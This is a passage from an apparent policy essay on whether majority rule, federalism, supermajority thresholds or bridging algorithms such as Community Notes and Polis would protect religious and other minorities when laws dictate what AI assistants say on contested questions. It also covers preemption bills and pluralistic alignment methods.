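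Suppose ten opponents of the abortion statement leave State A for State B, and ten supporters move the other way. The number of people living under a rule they like rises from 130 to 150. But the 20 opponents who remain in State A now face 80 supporters instead of 70, so they have even less chance of changing the law.

According to *Tiebout Model*, Tiebout himself called his model "extreme" because it assumes that people can move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from and need not live near a job. These assumptions are especially doubtful for AI laws, since hardly anyone would move because of what a chatbot says, and a dissenter would switch assistants long before moving. People choose a state for work, family and housing, and get its AI laws along with everything else.

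People who never move may still benefit from what other states learn. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". One state might require assistants to present several views on contested questions, and another might require companies to ask users how they want such questions answered. Legislators elsewhere could then copy whichever worked better. McConnell thinks local governments are more likely to try something unusual because they are smaller and more numerous, and because they compete for taxpayers. But an unusual law can also be especially bad, and the local minority has to live with it during the experiment.

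### State autonomy and local oppression

For black Americans in the South, the states were usually a greater danger to their rights than the consolidated national government that Patrick Henry warned about in 1788, when he opposed the US Constitution. Southern states protected slavery until the Civil War. They later segregated schools and kept most black citizens from voting, and their politicians defended this as a matter of states' rights. Congress did not outlaw most of this until the 1960s.

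National majorities haven't always been kinder to minorities than local ones. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 overrode the laws of northern states that had tried to protect people who had escaped slavery. In that case, the persecuted minority would have been safer if the northern states had kept more autonomy.

Both experiences support a national minimum of rights that states can exceed. Abizadeh considers federalism one way to give persistent minorities more equal power, but a minority that gains control of a state can mistreat the people it outnumbers there. A right to turn off a default set by the majority would protect the Witness in State A without stopping State B from doing more for its own dissenters.

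### One model in fifty states

Brandeis's idea that a state can serve as a laboratory depends on the experiment staying inside that state. To confine a rule to one state, an AI company that serves the same model to the whole country must find out where each user is, add the required instruction only to conversations in that state, and test whether the model follows it. It must also repeat the tests for every new model and decide what to do about travellers and people who disguise their location.

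The legal scholars Goldsmith and Volokh point out in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that internet companies already locate their users for advertising, fraud detection, pricing and legal compliance. In 1997, a federal court struck down New York's restrictions on sending pornography to minors online, partly because it thought websites couldn't exclude users from a particular state. Goldsmith and Volokh think that assumption no longer holds.

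Location matters less if the law regulates how companies train a model. A state that banned certain material from the training data would change the model for everyone, unless the company trained a second one.

Even when a company can confine a rule to one state, it may apply the rule everywhere. Suppose a state provides $100 million of a company's yearly profit, and a separate version for that state costs $5 million a year. The company will pay for the separate version if giving everyone the required answers would drive away $40 million worth of customers elsewhere, but not if the loss would be only $1 million. It would leave the state only if complying cost more than the state was worth, which is much more likely in a small state than in California or Texas.

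The abortion statement would probably stay in the state that required it, because millions of people elsewhere would resent it. The effects of a law that made assistants avoid a subject or leave out an option would be more likely to spread to other states, since fewer users would complain. People there would then get answers shaped by a legislature they can't vote for, and might never find out.

### What a case about pigs means for AI

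California has changed how farmers in other states keep their pigs. Proposition 12, which the state's voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped conditions. Each sow must have at least 24 square feet, according to Howe in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*. California imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. McConnell describes this as one state "effectively regulating a national market".

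Pork producers sued under the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, a state may not discriminate against trade between states or burden it unduly, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject, because the Constitution gives Congress power over that trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four.

All nine justices rejected the producers' main argument, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. They reasoned that many state laws have such effects, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains. The producers also argued that the law's costs to other states outweighed its benefits to Californians. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged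 a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to uphold the law because she thought courts couldn't weigh economic costs against moral benefits, a task Justice Neil Gorsuch compared to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Gorsuch and three other justices also said that producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that internet companies have the same options, so a company can't defeat a state law just because it prefers to run one national service. If they are right, *Ross* weakens the commerce argument that xAI made against Colorado's law. A company could still challenge the abortion statement on free speech grounds, which the pork producers could not use.

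One state might require the abortion statement while another bans it. The Congressional Research Service says the justices left open how courts should treat conflicting state laws. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a conflict alone would make either law invalid. An AI company could probably obey both laws by giving different answers in each state, though the conflict would be harder to avoid if both states regulated training.

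Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in part, wrote that California was trying to impose its "moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country, and that other states could do the same on contested questions such as immigration or abortion. But states have long made some moral choices about what people may sell. According to a CNN opinion article (2023), even the pork producers accepted that a state could ban goods made with child labour. *Ross* could also help people with minority views. If a large state required companies to let users change how assistants answer contested questions, companies might find it simplest to offer the setting everywhere.

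### Differences between countries

Moving abroad is usually much harder than moving to another state, so Tiebout's argument is weaker between countries. But a group that is tiny at home may share a religion with most people in another country. Danish Muslims, for example, might prefer an assistant built for Turkey, where companies have enough Muslim customers to justify the work of getting Islamic practice right. Turkey's insult laws would also affect that assistant, though, and Danish Muslims from a sect that Turkey's majority dislikes might be no better off.

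Rules can spread between countries for the same commercial reasons as between states. The European Union is such a large market that a company might apply the EU's ban on manipulative AI to all its users. Users elsewhere would probably welcome that, but they would have no vote if the EU later passed a rule they disliked. Americans can ask Congress to override a state law that affects the whole country, but there is no world legislature that can override an EU law.

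### What Congress has tried

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In 2025, senators tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. One version would have required states to comply to receive certain broadband funds (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill. That December, the executive order that singled out Colorado's law also called for a national law to preempt many state AI laws (White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The national law would not preempt state rules on child safety or on the government's own use of AI. The exception for government use would cover Idaho's bill.

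In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have affected several state laws on AI developers but not laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). It might therefore have left a state free to require the abortion statement. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption. In September, a Senate draft again combined federal power to block unsafe models with preemption of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

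By 4 December, the three leading federal bills had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

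These bills deal with dangerous models, so they would probably do little to stop a state from prescribing answers about abortion or blood transfusions. Congress could protect local minorities more directly by forbidding states to dictate how assistants answer adults' questions on contested subjects, while leaving states free to regulate harms and require disclosure. That would follow Madison's reasoning without giving the whole country one answer. But a national majority could use the same power to override the states and prescribe its own answers.

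## Would supermajority, consensus or bridging rules treat minorities better?

Supermajority, consensus and bridging rules change what it takes to win a vote, whereas cumulative voting changes who gets elected. A supermajority rule protects large minorities that prefer the status quo, but it does almost nothing for a group as small as the Jehovah's Witnesses. A bridging rule favours proposals with support across groups that usually disagree. It can give a small group much more weight, but only if whoever counts the votes recognises it as a group.

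### Raising the threshold

Among 100 voters, a two-thirds rule requires 67 votes to pass a law, so any 34 people can block one. If 40 people oppose the law requiring the abortion statement, it gets at most 60 votes and fails. If the only opponents of the rule about blood transfusions are two Jehovah's Witnesses, it passes with 98. The threshold would have to be 99 to give the Witnesses a veto, and any two people could then block any law, including one forbidding companies to slant answers secretly.

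A large majority of legislators doesn't always represent a large majority of the public. Idaho's House passed its chatbot bill with 84% of the votes cast, well over two thirds. But electoral districts can exaggerate a party's lead, so the party may get close to two thirds of the seats without persuading anyone on the other side.

When a law fails, each developer's existing default stands, although voters never approved that either. A two-thirds rule therefore favours having no law over having one. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

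- it always produces a result, even if the result is a tie
- it treats all voters alike (anonymity)
- it treats both options alike (neutrality)
- if two options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses the theorem as an argument against such rules. They treat voters alike but violate neutrality, because 60 votes for a law can lose to 40 against it.

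Whether that is a fault depends on what people are voting about. Neutrality makes sense when a society needs a common answer. On a question that doesn't need one, such as whether abortion is wrong, someone could reasonably want a rule biased towards having no law. But the same bias would also make it harder to pass a law against companies slanting their AI's answers.

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that supermajority rules protect only the minorities that like the status quo. In November 2008, about 52% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage, a few months after the state's highest court recognised a right to it. A two-thirds rule would have protected gay couples from that vote. But if the court had ruled the other way, gay couples would have been the ones seeking change, and the same rule would have required them to win two thirds of the vote.

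McGann concludes that simple majority rule gives the worst-off minority the most protection, because that minority needs fewer allies to overturn a bad decision. That protection depends on shifting coalitions, so it offers little to a minority that can't find allies under any rule. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt write that supermajority rules such as the US Senate's filibuster protect the interests of legislative minorities, but arguably not their rights.

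A legislature could meet part of McGann's objection by requiring a two-thirds vote to pass a law on contested answers but only a simple majority to repeal it. Opponents of the abortion statement could then repeal it once they had a majority. The Witnesses would still lose both the vote to pass a law and the vote to repeal it.

Another argument for supermajority rules is that they make decisions more stable. When there are three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Most legislators might prefer AI assistants that list several views to ones that endorse a single view, prefer ones that refuse to answer to ones that list views, and yet prefer ones that endorse a view to ones that refuse. A majority would then want to replace whichever option the legislature chose.

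The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff calculated how large a majority would prevent this in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). They treated policies as points on a map and assumed that each voter prefers whichever policy is nearer her own position. They also assumed, roughly, that voters' positions are most concentrated in one region and become steadily sparser around it. Under these conditions, no alternative can get 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. The exact limit is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))*ⁿ*, where *n* is the number of separate issues. This gives 50% for one issue and 56% for two, and never rises above about 63.2%.

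The second assumption fails when opinion is split into two camps. Suppose 70 people rate assisted dying 1 out of 10 and 30 people rate it 9. The average is 3.4, but all 70 prefer 1, so they can vote 70 to 30 to replace the average position with their own. The theorem therefore does not apply to a society divided into two fixed blocs, where persistent minorities are most likely to exist.

### A veto for every group

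John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president, proposed a way to protect minorities of any size. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he argued that a government should act only with a "concurrent majority". Each major interest affected by a policy would have to consent separately, so a small group's veto would be as strong as a large one's.

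Calhoun wanted to protect slavery. The North's population was growing faster than the South's, and he feared what a national majority would do. He had earlier argued that a state could declare federal laws void within its borders, and South Carolina tried to void two tariffs this way in 1832. His later scheme would have protected slaveholders, a minority in the country, from a majority that might free the people they held. Enslaved people were more than half of South Carolina's population by 1850, but they could not vote and would have had no veto.

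Group vetoes can serve better purposes. In Northern Ireland, they help unionists and nationalists share power. But Calhoun's version shows that their effects depend heavily on who counts as a group and who speaks for it. If leaders of the Jehovah's Witnesses could veto what assistants say about blood transfusions, a sixteen-year-old member who had begun to doubt their teaching would have no veto over their decision.

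Each additional group with a veto also makes a law less likely to pass. If ten groups each have an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about 11%. Usually no law would pass, and companies would go on choosing the answers.

### Agreement for different reasons

An overlapping consensus, an idea Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls, would avoid outvoting anyone. People keep their different moral and religious beliefs and look for principles on a particular subject that they can all accept for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such principles for AI is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm.

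The danger is that people agree only on words. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. The Catholic, the progressive and the Orthodox Jew could all sign a promise to avoid harm, but they disagree about whether an abortion harms somebody, so a model could not work out from the promise what to say to any of them.

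Gabriel sees the same difficulty with human rights. Rights against mistreatment have wide support, but they mostly rule out actions rather than specify which goals a system should pursue. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. He also wants people to keep affirming the principles after seeing them in use, which they might not do if the principles were only a vague promise.

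People may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on what it should conclude. All three women might want it to get medical facts right, describe their beliefs accurately, and tell them when a law has shaped an answer. The Catholic might want this because she believes lying is a sin, and the progressive because it respects her autonomy. But the woman with the dying father needs a full list of his options, and some Catholics would think it wrong to include assisted dying.

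### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging rules look for this kind of agreement in people's votes. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original system, which Twitter built before it became X. It predicts how a particular user *u* will rate a particular note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

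predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after the system has allowed for viewpoints.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if they match and negative if they clash.

The system adjusts all these numbers until they fit the existing ratings as closely as possible, without any data on who is on the left or the right. X's users see a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

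Suppose μ and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.3 for everyone, and raters have viewpoints of either 0.5 or −0.5. A partisan note has a viewpoint of 0.8 and an *i*ₙ of 0.1. Its predicted rating is 0.8 from raters on its own side (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) and 0 from the others (0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4). A second note has a viewpoint of 0 and an *i*ₙ of 0.5, so its predicted rating is 0.8 from everyone. Only the second note would appear, even if 90% of raters were on the partisan note's side.

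The system also penalises large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint numbers. It therefore attributes helpful ratings to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

Twitter had previously used a supermajority rule, which selected a note if 84% of its raters called it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with bridging in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, and those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. Democrats also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by the older methods, by about 3 percentage points, and Republicans did by about 10. Wojcik and colleagues worked for Twitter, but this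 is still good evidence that bridging can do better than a high threshold.

It didn't make both sides equally happy. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

Two features of the original system could also hurt small minorities. It gave each person a single viewpoint number, because a second one barely improved the predictions. One number can represent disagreement along the main political line, but it would miss the Orthodox Jew's view of abortion. The system also ignored raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional verdict on a note. This removed careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove someone who often dissented for good reasons. This rule and a similar test for note writers together excluded about half of all raters.

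Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, observe that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they look for a version that is harder to manipulate. Giving better raters more weight could help everyone, including minorities, if "better" meant consistent and well informed, but dissenters would lose influence if it meant agreeing with the final verdict.

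### The Polis score

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses a simpler bridging rule. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts people into groups that vote alike and then scores each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". For each group, Polis calculates

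(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the fraction one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few early votes from counting for too much.

Suppose 100 people fall into groups of 70 and 30, and all of them vote on two statements about AI.

| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
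| Assistants should say that an abortion ends a human life | 66 | 3 | 69 | 67/72 × 4/32 = 0.12 |
| Assistants should explain why people disagree about abortion | 49 | 21 | 70 | 50/72 × 22/32 = 0.48 |

The two statements have almost the same overall support, and both would pass a two-thirds rule. But the second scores four times as high because it has 70% support in both groups. The 30 people in the smaller group can defeat the first statement under this scoring, even though they are too few to block it under a two-thirds rule.

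A group of two can also have a large effect on the score if Polis identifies it. Suppose everyone except two Jehovah's Witnesses supports the rule about blood transfusions. If Polis puts the Witnesses in their own group, alongside groups of 70 and 28, the score is 71/72 × 29/30 × 1/4, or 0.24. If it combines them with the 28 to make a group of 30, the same votes produce a score of 71/72 × 29/32, or 0.89, so the Witnesses' objection has little effect.

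The second case is more likely, because Polis usually finds only a few groups. When vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, used Polis to discuss AI regulation in December 2024, it found five groups among 104 online voters, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Two people with an unusual religious belief would probably have been placed in one of those five groups.

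Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also produce odd results. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose 60 of the 100 people approve of a statement. Remesh gives it the highest score if 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, because both rates are 60%. Ignoring small adjustments in the formula, Polis scores the statement higher if 30 people from each group approve, since 30/70 × 30/30 is 0.43, while 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36.

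Polis would rank a statement that most of the larger group rejects above one that most people in both groups accept. It can even favor a statement with less support overall. A statement with 26 supporters in the larger group and all 30 in the smaller one has 56 supporters and a score of 0.37, which beats the statement with 60 supporters and equal rates of support in both groups. Such a rule protects the smaller group well, but members of the larger group could fairly complain that it gives them too little weight. Remesh's rule seems easier to defend as a way of treating both groups equally.

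### Who draws the groups

The Polis score depends on how the software divides people into groups, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. Polis fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement, places everyone on a two-dimensional map, and looks for clusters. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the standard method Polis uses to draw the map was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether its clustering method suits the purpose.

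Anyone who could choose the groups could decide the outcome. Suppose the same 100 people were divided into two mixed groups of 50, each with 35 people from the old majority and 15 from the old minority. The 69 supporters of the statement that scored 0.12 would be split 35 and 34, so it would score 36/52 × 35/52, or 0.47. The compromise statement, with 35 supporters in each group, would score 0.48. Redrawing the groups would remove almost all of the difference between the two scores without changing a vote. American legislators do something similar when they spread a minority's voters thinly across several districts.

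Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes three choices a designer must make before an AI system can follow society's values: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Each choice can be abused, for example by leaving out opponents, asking loaded questions, or grouping people to favor a preferred result. A vote can't settle these choices fairly, because its result would depend on the same choices. So if a legislature adopted a bridging rule for AI answers, the majority would still decide which groups the rule recognized.

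Participants could also manipulate the groups. A few dozen activists could agree to vote alike on every statement, so that Polis treated them as a separate group with something close to a veto. The majority could flood the discussion with statements about immigration, so that the map divided people by their views on that issue and grouped religious minorities with everyone else. People who volunteer to take part may also differ from the groups they seem to represent. After the online vote, for example, vTaiwan held a workshop in Taipei with 44 participants, all of them self-selected.

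Blair and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on a single set of groups. To score a statement, it uses each of the other statements to divide people into those who approve and those who disapprove, and checks whether the statement being scored has support on both sides. It then averages the results. In their tests on votes from French presidential elections and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, the rankings changed much less than Polis's when votes were missing. Having no fixed groups should also make it harder to win by redrawing group boundaries.

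The method may still overlook very small groups. In one version, a split between shares *w* and 1 − *w* of the population can score at most 4*w*(1 − *w*). That maximum is 1 for an even split but only about 0.08 for a split between 2 Witnesses and 98 other people. The average also covers every statement, and perhaps only one in fifty would be about blood. A group that differs from its neighbours on a single question would therefore barely affect the result, however important that question is to its members. A legislature that wants to protect such a group has to name it in advance, as Remesh's users usually do, and deal with disputes over which groups to include.

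### Averages and majorities in AI training

Researchers have run into the same problems when training AI systems on many people's judgements. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should save in imaginary crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues then proposed estimating each participant's values as a list of numbers and averaging the lists to guide the car.

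*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises Feffer's analysis with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton of how this averaging affects a minority. A minority of 30% gets its way in less than 30% of disputes, and its share shrinks as its disagreement with the majority grows.

A simplified case with only two values shows why. Each group's values are represented by an arrow, and dilemmas are assumed to come evenly from every direction. The average is an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. If the groups' arrows are at right angles, the minority wins about 26% of the decisions on which the groups disagree. At 150 degrees it wins about 12%, and at 170 degrees about 4%. When the groups want opposite things, the minority's influence mostly shortens the majority's arrow, which doesn't change the decisions.

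The minority does even worse if people exaggerate their values. A majority that knows the minority is pulling the average to the left can report values further to the right than it holds, until the average matches what it wanted. Feffer reports that this strategy is stable when the majority is large enough and the groups' values are close enough. Members of the majority don't need to coordinate.

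Feffer also considers choosing one participant at random and using that person's values. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and a group of 2% gets its way 2% of the time. But he thinks people might not want a stranger to decide for them. An AI assistant that followed this rule would give a different citizen's answer to a question about abortion each day.

Ordinary training similarly tends to favour the majority. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings tends towards whatever satisfies raters on average. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort raters into groups with similar preferences, learn a separate reward model for each group, and train the assistant to improve the result for the worst-off group.

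Suppose a group of 70 gives 9 out of 10 to an answer that endorses its view of abortion, and a group of 30 gives that answer 1. Both groups give 6 to an answer that explains several views. The average score is 6.6 for the endorsement and 6 for the explanation, so ordinary training would favour the endorsement. MaxMin-RLHF compares each answer's lowest group score, 1 and 6, and favours the explanation. But the method requires identifying the groups first, and because it favours the least satisfied group, an extreme group that hates every answer except its own could pull the assistant towards its view.

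In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens if developers keep disagreement in the training data. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers, mostly about gender, on a five-point scale. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of answers. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using the ratings in five different ways.

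| How the researchers handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting and six times as well as requiring consensus. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since the researchers had 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers. But extra data can't explain all of it, because averaging left one rating per answer and did almost as well. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2, so the dissenting rating still affects the result. Consensus probably did badly because it threw away most of the answers.

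These results show that majority voting wastes information, but not that minorities liked the resulting models better. Another AI model scored the toxicity, and toxicity is also a matter of opinion. For instance, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues also found that feedback from liberals and conservatives produced measurably different models, so a developer would still have to decide how many of each to recruit.

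Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that standard tests can hide harm to minorities, because a model that pleases most people can get a high average score while regularly failing one community. Developers often treat disagreement among raters as an error and discard those examples. In a small trial of four models on 91 difficult prompts, Bao and colleagues judged that only 13.7% of the responses dealt properly with the conflict or uncertainty in the question. They wrote the prompts to expose such failures, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

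Minority views can also disappear before anybody votes. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to summarise thousands of contributions to public debates, but they warn that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in training data and AI-written summaries. If 10,000 people commented on the rule about blood transfusions and 200 were Jehovah's Witnesses, a one-page summary might leave out their views, and legislators who relied on it would never learn that anyone objected.

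In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic used Polis to involve about 1,000 Americans in writing principles for a model. Bridging could not save the minority views that dropped out, because a rule that rewards agreement across groups also removes principles that only one group wants. The process also did not bind the company. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) rates such exercises from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system controls even when and how to consult the public. Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached level 1, where the public only informs the company's decision. A statute could make the result binding, but the choice of groups and statements would then matter much more.

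### What no rule can bridge

Some views, such as "abortion kills a child" and "abortion is ordinary health care", won't win support from both sides under any bridging formula. Wojcik and colleagues found that most notes on Twitter were highly polarised, and in such cases a bridging system normally shows nothing. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note likewise won't appear on a post unless people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

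If opposing groups don't agree on a correction to a post, showing nothing is a reasonable default, because people can still read the post and judge it. An AI assistant can't default to silence in the same way, because refusing to answer a question also affects the user and can favour one side. The law would need a further rule for questions where no answer has support across opposing groups, and a majority would probably write that rule.

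When bridging finds agreement, the agreement may be trivial. "People should treat each other with respect", for example, would score well in almost any consultation. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes this point about Polis and Remesh. It says the statements with the widest approval may be less relevant, and suggests looking for approval on the issues that matter most in the discussion. On abortion, though, the statements that matter most are the ones that divide people.

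Bridging can also block a just claim, since the majority is one of the groups that must agree. Suppose the white majority and black minority in Ingham and Kolodny's example used Polis to decide whether black citizens should have equal rights. If every white voter said no, the proposal would score almost zero and white supremacy would remain in force, as McGann would expect. A bridging rule will also give a low score to a true statement about evolution if one group rejects evolution.

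A bridging rule is more useful when people vote on whether a description is fair than when they vote on whether a belief is true. A Jehovah's Witness and a surgeon who disagree about whether refusing blood is right could both approve an account that explains the biblical reasons for refusing and states the medical risks accurately. A legislature could require assistants to use descriptions that score well with both people who hold a belief and people who reject it. It would have to recruit enough raters from small groups, because a group with only two raters can contribute at most 3/4 to a Polis score, even if both approve.

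## Is the charge of majority tyranny overstated?

Sceptics can show that voters usually leave minorities alone and that minorities often fare better under elected politicians than in referendums. But minorities do much worse on the few measures aimed at them, and a law on what AI assistants say about a minority's beliefs would be such a measure.

### How often majorities vote against minorities

Gamble's *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) examined more than three decades of American ballot measures on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official English and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

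The political scientists Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler disputed this view in 1998. According to Lewis's *Majority Rule* (2008), they found that statewide initiatives against gay rights passed less often than other statewide initiatives. Gamble had counted both city and state votes, so small electorates may explain part of her result, as Madison would have expected.

Gamble also looked only at measures about civil rights. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, used exit polls on 51 California propositions between 1978 and 2000 to see which voters won across all subjects. White people cast about 68% of the votes, so in theory they could have won every time. But a typical white voter had a 62% chance of being on the winning side, compared with 59% or 60% for otherwise similar black, Latino and Asian American voters.

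The results were very different for the less than 5% of propositions that directly targeted racial and ethnic minorities. On these, Latino voters had about a 40% chance of winning, compared with 71% for white voters.

A voter's overall record can hide such defeats. Suppose a Latino voter has a 60% chance of winning each of 95 ordinary propositions and a 40% chance of winning each of five that target minorities. She would win 59 of the 100 on average, and would still average 57 if she lost all five targeted ones. A Jehovah's Witness might likewise agree with nearly every AI law her state passes but be wronged by the one about blood transfusions. The California figures are good evidence against the objection's second premise, that the same people keep losing, but the objection can hold without that premise.

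Even when a measure targets a group, its members don't always vote together. Nearly 40% of Latino voters supported Proposition 227, which dismantled bilingual education in California. In Waldron's terms, the decisional minority (those who lost the vote) only partly overlapped with the topical minority (those whose rights were at stake).

European evidence is more encouraging. In *Tyranny of the Majority?*, Krämling (2024) studied popular votes in European democracies from 1990 to 2015 and found that more measures passed in favour of oppressed groups than against them. In *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, Vatter and Danaci (2010) concluded that such votes neither consistently harm minorities nor reliably protect them. The effect depends heavily on how well a minority is integrated and whether other people see its members as outsiders. If the same holds for AI laws, a well-integrated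 minority such as Catholics has less to fear than one more often seen as outsiders, such as Jehovah's Witnesses.

### Whether representatives behave better than voters

Counting how often minorities lose referendums doesn't show whether legislatures would have treated them better. The economist John Matsusaka points out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

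Switzerland is a much better comparison because both voters and politicians there have decided who becomes a citizen. Immigrants apply for citizenship to their local municipality, and in most municipalities residents used to vote on each applicant, usually by raising their hands at a meeting. In 2003 the Federal Court banned secret ballots on citizenship because rejected applicants have a right to know the reasons. Further rulings led about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to elected politicians.

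*Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) tracks about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009. After politicians took over citizenship decisions from voters, the rate at which immigrants became citizens rose by about 60%. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so applicants couldn't have timed them to benefit from the change.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011) compared all 50 states between 1995 and 2004 and found that those with direct democracy were more likely to pass proposals that harmed minorities. This strengthens the case for having legislatures set AI values, and gives some support to Masley's worry about letting the public vote on them directly.

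Hainmueller and Hangartner think the Swiss politicians rejected fewer applicants because they had to justify each rejection publicly and a court could overturn it, not because they were less prejudiced than the voters. Consistent with this explanation, moving decisions from voters to politicians helped most in the most xenophobic municipalities and among marginalised applicants, such as people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Successful appeals against arbitrary rejections led to more approvals afterwards only where politicians made the decisions.

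A legislature that passes a law on AI answers faces much less of this pressure. It doesn't have to give written reasons to each person it affects, and American legislators can usually refuse to testify about their motives. An agency that decides whether a particular answer breaks the law is more like a Swiss council. The Swiss result is therefore a good argument for making that agency give reasons and face appeals, but a weaker one for trusting the legislature that writes the law.

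### Are powerful minorities the greater danger?

Robert Dahl doubted that majorities rule often enough to tyrannise. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he argued that elections and party competition increase the number, size and variety of the minorities that leaders have to take into account, rather than producing majority rule. Dahl saw the American system as a compromise between the power of majorities and that of minorities, and thought the theory behind it "delicately papers over a number of cracks".

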